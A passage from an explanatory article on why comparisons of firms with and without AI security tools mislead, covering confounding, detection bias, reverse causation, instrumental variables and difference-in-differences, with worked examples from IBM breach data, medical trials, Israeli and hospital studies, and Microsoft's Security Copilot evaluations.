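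Well-run organisations differ from others in many ways at once. IBM compared 30 factors with the average breach, one at a time, and found that 21 of them went with lower costs. These include encryption, staff training, oversight by the board and AI-driven insights. The 21 differences add up to almost $3.8 million, when the average breach cost $4.44 million. This would imply that breaches at a firm with all 21 cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, which is hard to believe. More likely, the same organisations tend to have many of these factors, so the difference measured for each one partly reflects the others.

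Confounding can also hide a real benefit. In 2026 the average American breach cost $11.5 million. If American firms made up about a tenth of the sample, as they did in 2025, a group whose share of American firms was ten percentage points higher would have an average cost about $0.7 million higher. If American firms are also quicker to adopt AI, IBM's figure understates the saving. Banks are another example, since they buy more protection than most firms and attract more attackers.

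### Detection bias

A tool that finds breaches can change the average without changing what breaches cost. Suppose that firms without AI record ten breaches at $6 million each, an average of $6 million. An otherwise identical group of firms has AI, which reveals the same ten and five smaller ones that cost $1 million each. The average is now

$$\frac{10 \times 6 + 5 \times 1}{15} \approx 4.3$$

million dollars. The apparent saving is about $1.7 million per breach, close to IBM's figure, but nothing has been saved. The firms without AI also lost the $5 million, through small breaches that they never noticed.

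Including the small breaches can also lower the average duration. If the ten large breaches last 280 days each and the five small ones last 60, the average falls from 280 days to 207.

The same numbers could also have a more favourable explanation. Perhaps the AI caught five breaches early that would otherwise have grown to $6 million each. The firms without AI would then have had 15 large breaches and lost $90 million, still an average of $6 million per breach, and the tool would have saved $25 million. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many breaches each group had, and can't get this from IBM's sample.

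IBM's minimum of 2,960 records, if it still applied in 2026, would have reduced the problem by excluding the smallest breaches. It would not have removed the problem, because breaches of 3,000 and 100,000 records would both qualify. A better measure is each firm's total loss over a fixed period, including firms with no breach, provided investigators look equally hard for breaches in both groups. Counting breaches would create the opposite error, making a harmless tool look dangerous because the firms with AI would have 15 breaches and the others ten.

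### Two cases from medicine

Medical researchers have measured how large healthy-adopter bias can be. In the 1960s, the Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had had a heart attack and compared five drug treatments with a placebo. Candidates first took placebo pills for two months, and only those who took at least 80% of them could enter. About a third of the placebo group still went on to take less than 80% of their pills during the trial, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*.

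After five years, survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among the men who took their placebo faithfully than among those who did not (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 14.4). Mortality was 20.0% among men assigned to clofibrate, one of the drugs on trial, and 20.9% among men assigned to the placebo. The difference between men who did and did not take their placebo faithfully was therefore about twelve times as large as the difference between the drug and the placebo.

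In 1980 the trial's analysts adjusted for many differences between the men, but the gap remained. For decades doctors took this as proof that no adjustment could remove it. But in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) adjusted for 39 facts about each man at the start of the trial and used updates to most of them from visits every four months. This let them account for men who took fewer pills as their health declined. The gap shrank to between −0.7 and 4.5 points, depending on the statistical model.

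Adjustment can work, but here it required medical records of a quality that no study of security tools has had. The new estimates are also imprecise, with an interval from −12.2 to 13.2 for the main one. Murray and Hernán could tell when their adjustment had succeeded, because a placebo should have almost no effect on deaths. Someone who adjusts a comparison of AI users and non-users doesn't know the true effect, so they can't check the result this way.

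In the second case, researchers made an observational comparison and ran a randomized trial in the same workforce. American employers spend about $8 billion a year on wellness programmes, partly because earlier studies found that the programmes reduce medical costs. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif created a programme at the University of Illinois with health screening, an online health assessment and activities such as classes. They randomly assigned 3,300 of the 4,834 employees who enrolled in the study to be offered the programme, and the other 1,534 to a control group that could not join. Of those offered the programme, 56% completed the screening and assessment.

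| Who is compared | Period | Difference in medical spending |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and non-participants | Year before the programme | $115 a month lower |
| Participants and non-participants | First year of the programme | $138 a month lower |
| Employees offered the programme and the control group | First year of the programme | $11 a month higher (not statistically significant) |

An employer who saw only the middle row would have concluded that the programme saved $1,658 per participant per year. But participants already spent $1,384 a year less than non-participants before the programme began, which accounts for about five sixths of that gap. The trial found no saving. Jones and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who took part, and the 99% confidence interval excluded the observational estimate. Their observational estimate agreed with earlier observational studies,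 which suggests that those studies had the same bias.

Other wellness programmes may attract different people or last longer, so the trial doesn't prove that such programmes never work. Before the programme, participants were more likely than other employees to have taken sick leave, so an analyst who expected them to be healthier and harder-working on every measure would have adjusted some results in the wrong direction.

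### What comparisons of security measures have found

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviewed 18 studies, which together tested 128 links between a security measure and an outcome. None of the studies was a randomized trial. Most compared the odds of an incident at organisations with a measure to the odds at those without it.

In several studies, incidents were less common at organisations that exposed fewer systems to the internet, configured them more strictly, or installed security updates quickly. In Marsh's data, strict configuration had the strongest association with fewer claims, at 5.58, where 1 means no association. The next strongest measure was at 2.92, and multi-factor authentication was at 1.44.

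The review's evidence on AI comes from IBM's 2023 report, in which, of four kinds of monitoring, "AI, machine-learning-driven insights" had the strongest association with lower costs. Woods and Seymour concluded that the evidence did not support endorsing any particular type of monitoring, let alone a product.

The review also shows how much an organisation's size can matter. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Researchers who compare AI users with non-users without accounting for size could easily mistake a difference in size for an effect of the tool.

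One result in the review is a sign of healthy-adopter bias. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step has no obvious effect on whether a victim can rebuild its systems and refuse to pay. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor authentication are generally more mature and therefore better at recovering. This seems to explain most of the gap, though a second login step might sometimes keep attackers out of the systems that hold backups, making it easier to refuse to pay.

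More recent insurance data have the same limitation. Insurance Portal, a Canadian trade publication, describes a 2025 report in which Marsh McLennan again linked security measures to claims. Software that detects attacks on individual computers seemed to work best when firms installed it on a high percentage of their machines and set it to block attacks. IBM's 2025 figures also improve with greater use of AI, from 284 days without AI to 243 with limited use and 204 with extensive use.

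Careful firms are likely both to buy an AI tool and to install it more thoroughly. If firms that use more of the tool have better results, their carefulness may therefore be the reason, though readers often take the pattern as a sign of cause and effect. A similar pattern appeared in the Coronary Drug Project, where men who took more of a placebo lived longer.

Woods and Seymour warn against taking this scepticism too far, arguing that correlations are a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them. For example, closing an unused entrance to a network removes a route that attackers are known to use. The measures that did best in the review are also routine work that vendors find hard to sell. This argument works well for security updates but is weaker for a tool that summarises or sorts alerts, because the tool's benefit depends on what analysts do with the results.

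### Negative controls

A researcher can test for healthy-adopter bias with a negative control, an outcome that the tool can't affect but that depends on the same hidden differences between firms. If adopters do better on that outcome too, something other than the tool must be causing that difference.

In the example of 1,000 firms, suppose that the researcher also counts laptops that employees leave on trains. An AI tool that watches network traffic can't prevent these losses. If 3% of well-run firms and 9% of the others lose a laptop this way in a year, then 4.8% of adopters and 7.8% of non-adopters do. The relative risk is 0.62, the same as for breaches, so the tool appears to reduce laptop losses by the same 38% that the vendor reports for breaches.

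Real examples are similar. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* reviews studies of people who took a placebo. In one, women who took less than 80% of their pills had twice the rate of hip fractures of women who took more. In another, people who took their placebo consistently had fewer traffic and workplace accidents. Adherence was not linked to some other outcomes, including wrist fractures, so a researcher who had used only wrist fractures as a negative control would have missed the bias. In the Illinois table, the negative control is spending in the year before the programme, which the programme could not have affected.

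The control can also be a different product. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* studied whether people vaccinated against shingles were less likely to develop dementia, and repeated the analysis with the flu vaccine to look for differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't. A study of an AI tool could likewise repeat its analysis with another product that well-run firms tend to buy.

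IBM's 2025 edition happens to include such a comparison. Organisations with "quantum security tools" had breaches that cost $196,951 less than average. These tools mainly prepare a firm's encryption for future quantum computers, and no attacker is known to have had a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption during the study period. Yet the difference is 88% as large as the $223,503 associated with AI-driven insights. The control is imperfect because a firm preparing for quantum computers may inventory its encryption and find ordinary weaknesses. But it is hard to see how that would save almost $200,000 per breach, and the obvious alternative explanation is that firms that plan years ahead are good at security in general.

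A negative control that shows no difference between adopters and non-adopters is less informative than one that does, because it can miss a bias that affects only the main outcome. For example, attackers may target certain firms for the data they hold, which affects breaches but not lost laptops. The researcher should also choose the control before seeing the results, because someone who tries twenty will probably find one that looks reassuring.

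### The E-value

When no negative control is available, a researcher can at least calculate how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. The usual measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, give the formula for a relative risk $RR$ above 1:

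$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

For a relative risk below 1, the researcher first divides 1 by it. In the example of 1,000 firms, $1/0.615$ is 1.625, and

$$E = 1.625 + \sqrt{1.625 \times 0.625} \approx 2.6$$

To explain the whole result, a hidden factor that is equally strongly associated with adoption and with breaches must have a relative risk of at least 2.6 for each. If one association is weaker, the other must be stronger. Bad management, the hidden factor in the example, is just strong enough. Badly run firms make up 80% of non-adopters and 30% of adopters, a ratio of 2.7, and their breach risk is three times that of well-run firms.

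Inoue and colleagues also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With 1,000 firms, the interval in the example runs from 0.33 to 1.16. Because it already includes 1 (no effect) without any hidden factor, the E-value is 1. With 10,000 firms, the upper end of the interval would be 0.75, with an E-value of 2.0.

An E-value means little until the researcher compares it with known differences. In a study of income and mortality, Inoue and colleagues used a related measure and found that the result could hold even if a hidden factor were three times as strong as sex. For a security tool, staffing or size would be a natural comparison. An E-value of 2.6 is not reassuring if badly run firms can easily have three times the breach risk. By contrast, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes has an E-value of about 11, and it is hard to think of an overlooked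 difference that large.

The formula also works for a ratio of average costs. IBM's $5.93 million divided by $4 million is 1.48, which gives an E-value of 2.3. The shortage of security skills, with a cost ratio of 1.4 in 2025, could not explain the gap alone. But the hidden factor can combine many differences, and poor staffing, complicated systems and weak oversight together might reach 2.3. IBM provides no confidence interval, so readers can't calculate the more cautious E-value for the end of the interval.

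Neither method can detect bias that comes from how firms find their breaches. In the example where AI revealed five small breaches, the two groups of firms were identical, so they would lose the same number of laptops and an E-value would have no hidden factor to measure. The average cost would still be $1.7 million lower in the group with AI.

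## When an incident leads to adoption

While healthy-adopter bias makes a security tool look better than it is, two other errors tend to have the opposite effect and can make a good tool look useless or even harmful. Firms often buy protection just after a breach, so the breach leads to the purchase (reverse causation). Firms that attackers target heavily also tend to buy more protection, which causes what medical researchers call confounding by indication.

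### Reverse causation

Suppose none of 1,000 firms has a particular AI tool at the start of a year. During the year, 100 of them suffer a breach, and half of those then buy the tool. Ten percent of the other 900 also buy it. At the end of the year, a researcher asks every firm whether it has the tool and whether it had a breach in the past 12 months.

| | Had a breach | Had no breach | Share with a breach |
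|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the end of the year | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Non-users at the end of the year | 50 | 810 | 6% |

All 100 breaches happened at firms that did not yet have the tool, so the survey provides no evidence of whether it works, even though users appear to have six times the risk.

Waiting another year helps, but a survey that still covers the first year can mislead. Suppose that in the second year every firm has a 10% risk without the tool and a 5% risk with it, and that no more firms buy it. A survey covering only the second year would correctly show that users have half the risk. A survey covering both years would show that 39% of users and 15% of non-users had a breach, so a tool that halves the risk would seem to multiply it by 2.6.

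*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that attacks lead to purchases. It covers 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020, each matched with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not reported an attack. Data on both groups came from a commercial database of installed products. The table shows how many of four core types of security software the average firm had.

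| | Victims | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, before the attacks | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| 2022, after the attacks | 1.91 | 1.37 |

The small difference in 2018 was not statistically significant. By 2022 the victims had 39% more of the core types than the matched firms, and someone with only the 2022 records might have concluded that security software makes ransomware attacks more likely. The victims' total number of products also rose faster, though not by a statistically significant amount. Some of the matched firms may have hidden an attack. If so, the real response to attacks is probably larger than the table shows.

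*Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 listed American firms over eight years and found that IT investment and breaches influence each other.

### Confounding by indication

Patients who receive the strongest drugs are often the sickest, so they may die more often than other patients even if the drugs help. In medicine, this is called confounding by indication, where the indication is the reason for giving a treatment. The same problem arises in security because firms that face a high threat of attack, such as banks, often buy protection for that reason. Comparing them with other firms can therefore make a tool look less effective than it is, even if they installed it years before their first breach.

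Suppose a tool halves every firm's risk of a breach. Of 1,000 firms, 200 are heavily targeted and have a 20% risk without the tool, while the other 800 have a 4% risk. Three quarters of the targeted firms use the tool, compared with a quarter of the others.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted firms | 15 breaches in 150 firms (10%) | 10 breaches in 50 firms (20%) |
| Other firms | 4 breaches in 200 firms (2%) | 24 breaches in 600 firms (4%) |
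| All firms | 19 breaches in 350 firms (5.4%) | 34 breaches in 650 firms (5.2%) |

The tool works equally well in both kinds of firm, but the overall comparison suggests that it does nothing.

The causal model of cyber risk in *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) explains how this happens. As summarised in *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022), threat causes harm, security weakens that effect, and exposure strengthens it. Exposure includes both the ways into a firm's systems and the assets an attacker could reach. For example, a firm that blocks eight of ten serious attacks has better security than a firm that blocks one of two, but it suffers two breaches while the other suffers one.

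Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can link more security spending, or more diligent updating, to more compromised systems. But once researchers account for threat and exposure, security helps explain which organisations attackers compromise. Exposure is fairly easy to approximate from a firm's size, locations and online services, but threat is harder to approximate. Von Skarczinski and colleagues had survey data from 5,000 German firms but no adequate measure of threat, so they had to assume that the firms' other characteristics reflected it.

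Confounding by indication biases results in the opposite direction from healthy-adopter bias, and nobody can assume which is larger. In the earlier example of well-run firms, good management alone gave users 0.62 times the breach risk of non-users. If attackers' interest separately multiplies users' risk by 1.2, a useless tool still appears to prevent about a quarter of breaches. If it multiplies the risk by 1.6, the two biases almost cancel out, and if it doubles the risk, the tool appears to increase breaches by about a quarter.

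When a vendor's customers face more attacks than other firms, its figures understate the benefit only if the effect of the extra attacks outweighs all the other differences between the two groups. A vendor that points to the attacks alone has not shown that its figures are too low. A study that finds no benefit is open to the same doubt, because differences between the groups may hide a real one.

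### A study of 993 Israeli firms

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both problems with an unusually good survey. Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate sent it to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees. Firms were required to complete it, and 81% did, between July 2020 and March 2021. The sample excluded finance, health, education and agriculture, which other bodies regulate.

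Firms reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. Six of the measures were basic: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, antivirus or similar software, products the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. The study covers the 993 firms that knew of a security directive the government published in June 2017. On average they used 15 of the measures, and 46% had handled an attack.

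Gandal and colleagues found that each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher probability of an incident, even after they adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry and use of online services. The standard error was 0.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Measures such as passwords and encryption do not provoke attacks, so the likely explanations are that firms added measures after an incident, or that the adjustments did not fully capture how attractive a firm was to attackers.

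### How an instrumental variable works

Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of the measures themselves. An instrumental variable changes how much protection firms have but has no other connection with their incidents. The clearest example would be a lottery in which a government gives 500 of 1,000 firms vouchers for an AI tool.

1. Compare breaches by voucher rather than by use of the tool. Over the next year, 40 of the 500 firms with a voucher suffer a breach (8%), against 50 of the 500 without one (10%). The difference is 2 percentage points.
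2. Compare use of the tool. Of the firms with a voucher, 300 use it (60%), against 100 of the others (20%). The difference is 40 points.
3. Divide the first difference by the second. If 40 more users per 100 firms mean 2 fewer breaches per 100 firms, the tool lowers a user's risk by 2/40, or 5 percentage points.

Reverse causation and confounding by indication drop out, because a firm's breaches and enemies have no influence on the lottery. With $Y$ for the outcome, $S$ for the amount of security and $Z$ for the instrument (1 with a voucher, 0 without), the calculation is

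$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{Z=1} - \bar{Y}_{Z=0}}{\bar{S}_{Z=1} - \bar{S}_{Z=0}}$$

The method depends on three conditions:

- The instrument has to change the amount of security. Here it does, from 20% to 60%.
- The instrument must have no link with anything else that affects the risk of a breach. The lottery takes care of this, apart from chance.
- The instrument must affect breaches only through the tool. If each voucher came with a free security inspection, the calculation would credit the tool with the benefits of the inspection.

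Data can confirm the first condition, but the others rest largely on argument. Even a perfect instrument estimates the effect only for firms whose behaviour it changes, which in the example are those that use the tool because they received a voucher. The tool may do more or less for firms that would have bought it anyway.

Gandal and colleagues used whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directive, a guidance document of more than 140 pages, as their instrument, since they had no lottery. Of the 993 firms, 384 said they had, and the other 609 had implemented it partly or not at all. The directive came out about two years before the earliest incidents in the study, so firms that followed it had probably taken their precautions before those incidents.

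The published averages are enough for a simple version of the calculation. Incidents affected 42% of the firms that had fully implemented the directive and 49% of the others. The firms with full implementation used 15.8 measures on average, and the others used 14.7.

$$\frac{0.42 - 0.49}{15.8 - 14.7} = \frac{-0.07}{1.1} \approx -0.064$$

Each additional measure therefore seems to lower the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points. Because the published figures are rounded, this estimate could be anywhere from 5 to 8 points. The full analysis also adjusts for the firms' characteristics, which reduces the estimate to 4.7 points.

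| Change in the chance of an incident | Ordinary regression | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional measure | 2.3 points higher | 4.7 points lower |
| All six basic measures | 9.5 points higher | 37.9 points lower |

The best-known result, at the bottom right of the table, is for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, and use cloud services and e-commerce. Gandal and colleagues estimate that using all six basic measures reduces these firms' chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

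That estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 81 points lower to 5 points higher. The p-value is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, though Gandal and colleagues note that a one-tailed test, which looks only for a benefit, gives a p-value below 0.05.

The model also subtracts the same 38 points from every firm's risk, which cannot be right for all of them. A small firm with none of the listed risk factors starts at 26%, so its predicted risk with all six measures is about −12%. With 18 measures instead of 13, the same model lowers the riskiest firms' risk from 81% to 58%. An alternative model that keeps every probability between 0 and 100% lowers it from 76% to 58%.

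### Whether the directive is a good instrument

The instrument meets the first condition. After adjustment, firms that had implemented the directive used 1.24 more measures than the others, and the F-statistic was about 26. Researchers commonly treat values below 10 as a sign of a weak instrument.

The other conditions are much more doubtful. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant. They do not think that every firm in the first group followed all 140 pages of instructions. They argue that vigilance is as good as random, because firms that look alike in the data may or may not be vigilant, and that it affects incidents only through the security measures a firm adopts.

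But vigilance is close to the trait that distinguishes a healthy adopter. A vigilant firm may configure its firewall more carefully, act sooner on a warning or keep fewer systems online, and its answers to 20 yes-or-no questions could still stay the same. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* concludes that a measure's effectiveness depends more on how an organisation implements it than on whether the organisation has it. If so, the instrument removes much of the reverse causation but reintroduces some healthy-adopter bias.

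The division in the formula magnifies this problem. If vigilance changes the chance of an incident by $\gamma$ through other routes, the formula gives

$$\beta + \frac{\gamma}{\bar{S}_{Z=1} - \bar{S}_{Z=0}}$$

instead of the true effect $\beta$. Firms that had implemented the directive were only 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic measures, after adjustment. Each point that vigilance takes off the risk by another route therefore adds 6.5 points to the apparent benefit of the measures. If vigilance lowered the risk by just 6 points in other ways, it would account for the entire 38.

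Gandal and colleagues also report how often each kind of firm had an incident:

| | Directive fully implemented | Directive partly or not implemented |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

The paper attributes the large gap in the top row to timing, since firms that had not followed the directive may have adopted the six measures only after an incident. The gap would also appear if vigilant firms got more out of the same measures. Adoption dates would help distinguish the two explanations, but the survey did not collect them.

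Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the directive because of an incident, a flaw in the instrument that would make the measures look less useful than they are. They conclude that their estimate is probably conservative, but their argument addresses only that flaw. Other benefits of vigilance would make the measures look more useful than they are, possibly by a larger amount.

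The outcome measure also has limits. Firms were asked to count attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. The study measures attacks that needed a response, although its abstract describes the result as a lower likelihood "of being breached".

The study is strong evidence that a simple comparison can have the wrong sign, but weaker evidence about how much security measures help. It does not estimate the effect of any single measure, so it cannot support a claim about a particular AI product.

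### Two studies of American hospitals

This research often focuses on hospitals because American law requires them to disclose breaches and a commercial database records what software they use. Two studies using such data reached very different conclusions.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, matched 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013 with records of more than 5,000 hospitals. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Hospitals with more technologies had more breaches, contrary to what the researchers had expected. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

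The study's measure of security could produce this result by itself. For each hospital, the study used the average number of technologies over all the years. Suppose a hospital had one technology in 2005 and 2006, suffered a breach in 2006, and had six technologies from 2007 onwards. Its average is 4.9, so the analysis treats it as well equipped when the breach happened.

Angst and colleagues tested for reverse causation. For example, they checked whether technologies in 2005 predicted breaches in 2006 or 2007, and their results hardly changed. Purchases after a breach are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but confounding by indication remains possible. Their model uses a hospital's size to predict how it adopts technology, but doesn't adjust its breach risk for size directly. They also counted a breach in a hospital group as a breach at every hospital in the group. If large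 groups buy more security technology, this counting method would link the technology to breaches even if the technology had no effect.

The researchers suggest that some hospitals adopt technology "symbolically", for appearances, while others build it into their routines. More technology was associated with a rising risk of breaches in the first group and with no clear trend in the second. However, the researchers did not observe how any hospital used its technology. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals by breach history and took the names for the groups from theory.

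*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security investments made before an incident (proactive) with those made after one (reactive). The study covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to a Temple University course summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. In a version of the analysis that converts the security technologies into monetary values, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower rate of breaches (hazard ratio 0.960). Reactive investment made no difference (0.998).

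Distinguishing purchases made before a breach from those made after improves the evidence, but it doesn't show that proactive spending caused the lower breach rate. Hospitals that buy protection before a breach may be better run, and those that have already suffered one may be more attractive targets. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for hospitals' choice of when to invest, but such corrections rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

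One of Kwon and Johnson's results suggests that some healthy-adopter bias remains. Where hospitals invested under legal pressure, the apparent benefit of proactive investment almost disappeared, with a combined hazard ratio of about 0.99. Their explanation is that hospitals learn more from investments they choose themselves. Another is that voluntary investment is a sign of good management, while legally required investment is not.

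### What dated adoption records would settle

With dates for both installations and breaches, a researcher can count each firm's months before installation as time without the tool. In the example of 1,000 firms, all 100 breaches would then fall in months without it, and the sixfold risk among users would disappear. The researcher could also count how many firms bought the tool shortly after a breach, and check whether the Israeli firms that had all six basic measures but had not followed the directive did adopt late.

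Analysts need to know when a tool came into use, as well as when the firm bought it. A firm may buy a tool in January, switch it on in March and let it block attacks only from June. Analysts also need to know both when an attacker got in and when the firm found out. In IBM's sample, firms took more than 200 days on average to find and contain a breach. If an AI tool installed in March reveals an intrusion that began in November, an analyst who has only the date of discovery will count the breach as a failure of the tool.

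Dated records also allow a fairer test of whether security tools protect firms, because researchers can start with the tools firms had before they were attacked. In the 2018 figures from Hajizada and colleagues, future victims had an average of 2.43 security products and the matched firms had 2.46, which gives no sign that owning more products kept ransomware away. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and a count of products doesn't show how well firms used them.

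Even perfect dates for adoptions and incidents would not explain why a firm bought a tool when it did. A company that expects an attack, perhaps because a competitor has just suffered one, may install a tool the week before it is breached. The records would show that the tool was in place first, but the comparison would still be biased against the tool.

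## Before-and-after studies of a vendor's customers

Vendors of cloud software know when each customer started using a tool, because their systems log every use. In November 2024 Microsoft published the first study to use such logs to measure the effect of a generative AI tool in working security operations centres. The tool, Security Copilot, summarises incidents and suggests how to respond. The study's main result was that adopters resolved incidents 30% faster by the third month, relative to similar firms without the tool.

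### Difference-in-differences

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed rather than their levels. The figures in this invented example are average times to resolve an incident.

| | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | 18 minutes less |
| Non-adopters | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 5 minutes less |

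Someone who looked only at the adopters would report a 30% improvement, and someone who compared the two groups after adoption would report 7%. But non-adopters also got 5 minutes faster, perhaps because the attacks became simpler. If adopters would have gained the same 5 minutes without the tool, its effect is the other 13:

$$(42 - 60) - (45 - 50) = -13$$

Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out, so the comparison isn't biased if adopters have always been better managed. The method depends on the unobservable assumption of parallel trends, which is that without the tool, the adopters' times would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' times did.

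The assumption that adopters' times would have fallen as much as non-adopters' without the tool can be applied in minutes or percentages. Non-adopters' times fell by 10%. The same percentage fall would have taken adopters from 60 minutes to 54, so the tool would account for the further drop to 42 minutes, a reduction of 22%. Microsoft's researchers used percentages, by analysing the logarithm of each resolution time. They argued that if attacks become harder to investigate, one firm's average might rise from 10 minutes to 12, and an average of 100 minutes at another firm would then rise to 120 rather than 102.

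Parallel trends can easily fail when firms choose when they adopt a tool. Suppose a firm normally takes 50 minutes per incident, slows to 70 during a wave of attacks, buys a useless tool and then returns to 50 as the wave passes. If similar firms stayed at 50 throughout, the tool appears to save 20 minutes.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, recommends plotting the gap between the groups in each period before adoption, checking whether the data could have revealed a worrying divergence, and reporting how the conclusions change if trends were not quite parallel. A plot would expose the wave of attacks in the example, but not a budget increase that paid for the tool and two more analysts in the same month.

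### How Microsoft chose the comparison firms

Microsoft used propensity matching to find non-adopters that resembled the adopters. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a firm adopts the tool, given what the analyst knows about it. Microsoft calculated it from each firm's market segment, industry, country, "strategic category" and number of seats for each Microsoft security product, then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose score was closest. A bank with an estimated 30% chance of adopting might be paired with an insurer at 29%.

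Matching on a single score is practical because few firms would be alike on every characteristic. But it balances only the characteristics that go into the score, and Microsoft's score included no measure of the number of analysts, the security budget or recent breaches.

The final sample had 89 adopters and 88 matched firms, one of which was matched to two adopters. Together they had 95,522 incidents. The study is less precise than that number suggests, because incidents at the same firm share the same staff and procedures. Microsoft's researchers allowed for this in their standard errors.

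| Time since adoption | Resolution time, relative to matched firms | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 3% longer | 0.82 |
| Second month | 13% shorter | 0.40 |
| Third month and later | 30% shorter | 0.0487 |

Adopters had averaged 58 minutes per incident beforehand, so 30% is roughly 17 minutes. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to 51%.

Microsoft's researchers suggest that firms needed time to learn how to use the tool, which is plausible. Chance is another possible explanation, since three independent tests of a useless tool have about a 14% probability of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The increase from 13% to 30% may also partly reflect a change in which firms the researchers counted, because only firms that adopted early enough could contribute to the third estimate.

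Using logarithms affects what the 30% means. Suppose a firm has one incident that lasts 10 minutes and another that lasts 600, and the tool halves the short one but doesn't change the long one. The average logarithm then falls by an amount equivalent to a 29% reduction, while the total time falls from 610 minutes to 605. A firm that wants to save analysts' hours would need to know the change in total time.

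### The choices behind the 30%

The researchers counted only incidents that firms resolved within 12 hours, because longer ones often depend on shift changes and new priorities. However, this selects incidents by the outcome the tool is supposed to change. Suppose nine incidents take one hour each and a tenth takes 11 hours, for an average of two hours. If the tool delays the tenth to 13 hours, the true average rises to 2.2 hours, but the incident drops out of the data and the recorded average falls to one hour. The error can also go the other way, since a tool that shortens a 20-hour incident to 10 hours adds a slow incident to the data. The limit also excludes long investigations, which probably include many of the most serious attacks.

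Adopters also had to have used Copilot at least 200 times, which excludes firms that tried it and gave up. Suppose 100 firms start using a tool that does nothing. Half of them are expanding their security teams and will get 20% faster anyway, and the other half will not change. If 40 of the expanding firms but only 10 of the others reach 200 uses, those 50 firms improve by an average of 16%. Matched firms with an even split improve by 10%. The requirement therefore creates an apparent benefit of 6 percentage points, which counting all 100 firms would remove. Selecting heavy users carries the same risk as selecting the men who faithfully took their placebo in the Coronary Drug Project.

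To their credit, the researchers published the results of changing these choices. The table shows their five variations, each with weekly adjustments for time.

| Change to the analysis | Reduction in resolution time | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Include incidents of up to two days | 32% | 0.064 |
| Require 400 uses | 30% | 0.055 |
| Require only 100 uses | 30% | 0.046 |
| Adjust for the categories of alert | 29% | 0.061 |
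| Drop the minimum length for incidents | 23% | 0.164 |

Monthly adjustments gave similar results. The estimate was fairly stable, staying between 23% and 33% across all ten versions, but only two p-values were below 0.05. Its statistical significance therefore depends on small decisions. None of the versions included firms that had barely used the tool.

The researchers also warned that a SOC might adopt Copilot because its budget had grown. The same money could pay for more analysts, training and other software, and they thought the effects of these could not be separated from Copilot's using usage data alone. They added that the firms willing to pay for Copilot are probably those that gain most from it, so even a correct estimate for adopters would be too high for other firms.

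The main analysis treats everything before adoption as a single period, so the results do not show whether adopters were already getting faster. A small departure from parallel trends would matter. If, without Copilot, adopters would have improved by 10% more than the matched firms, the estimated reduction falls from 30% to 22%, and the confidence interval runs from a 46% reduction to an 11% increase.

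### The March 2025 follow-up

Microsoft's next study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (2025), used similar methods for four other measures. In the main analysis, the probability that a firm had to reopen an incident was 68% lower with Copilot (p = 0.006), and incidents contained 23% fewer alerts. Copilot was also associated with 18% less time to classify alerts about possible data leaks and 54% less time to resolve conflicting device policies.

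The reduction in reopened incidents depended heavily on one data filter. Without the filter, that reduction was 19% and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.137), and the reduction in alerts per incident fell from 23% to 13%.

A p-value of 0.006 remains significant after a correction for testing four outcomes, but that correction doesn't account for the choice of filter. The unfiltered result is compatible with both no benefit and a useful one, so it doesn't show that Copilot has no effect. A buyer has little reason to plan around 68% rather than 19%.

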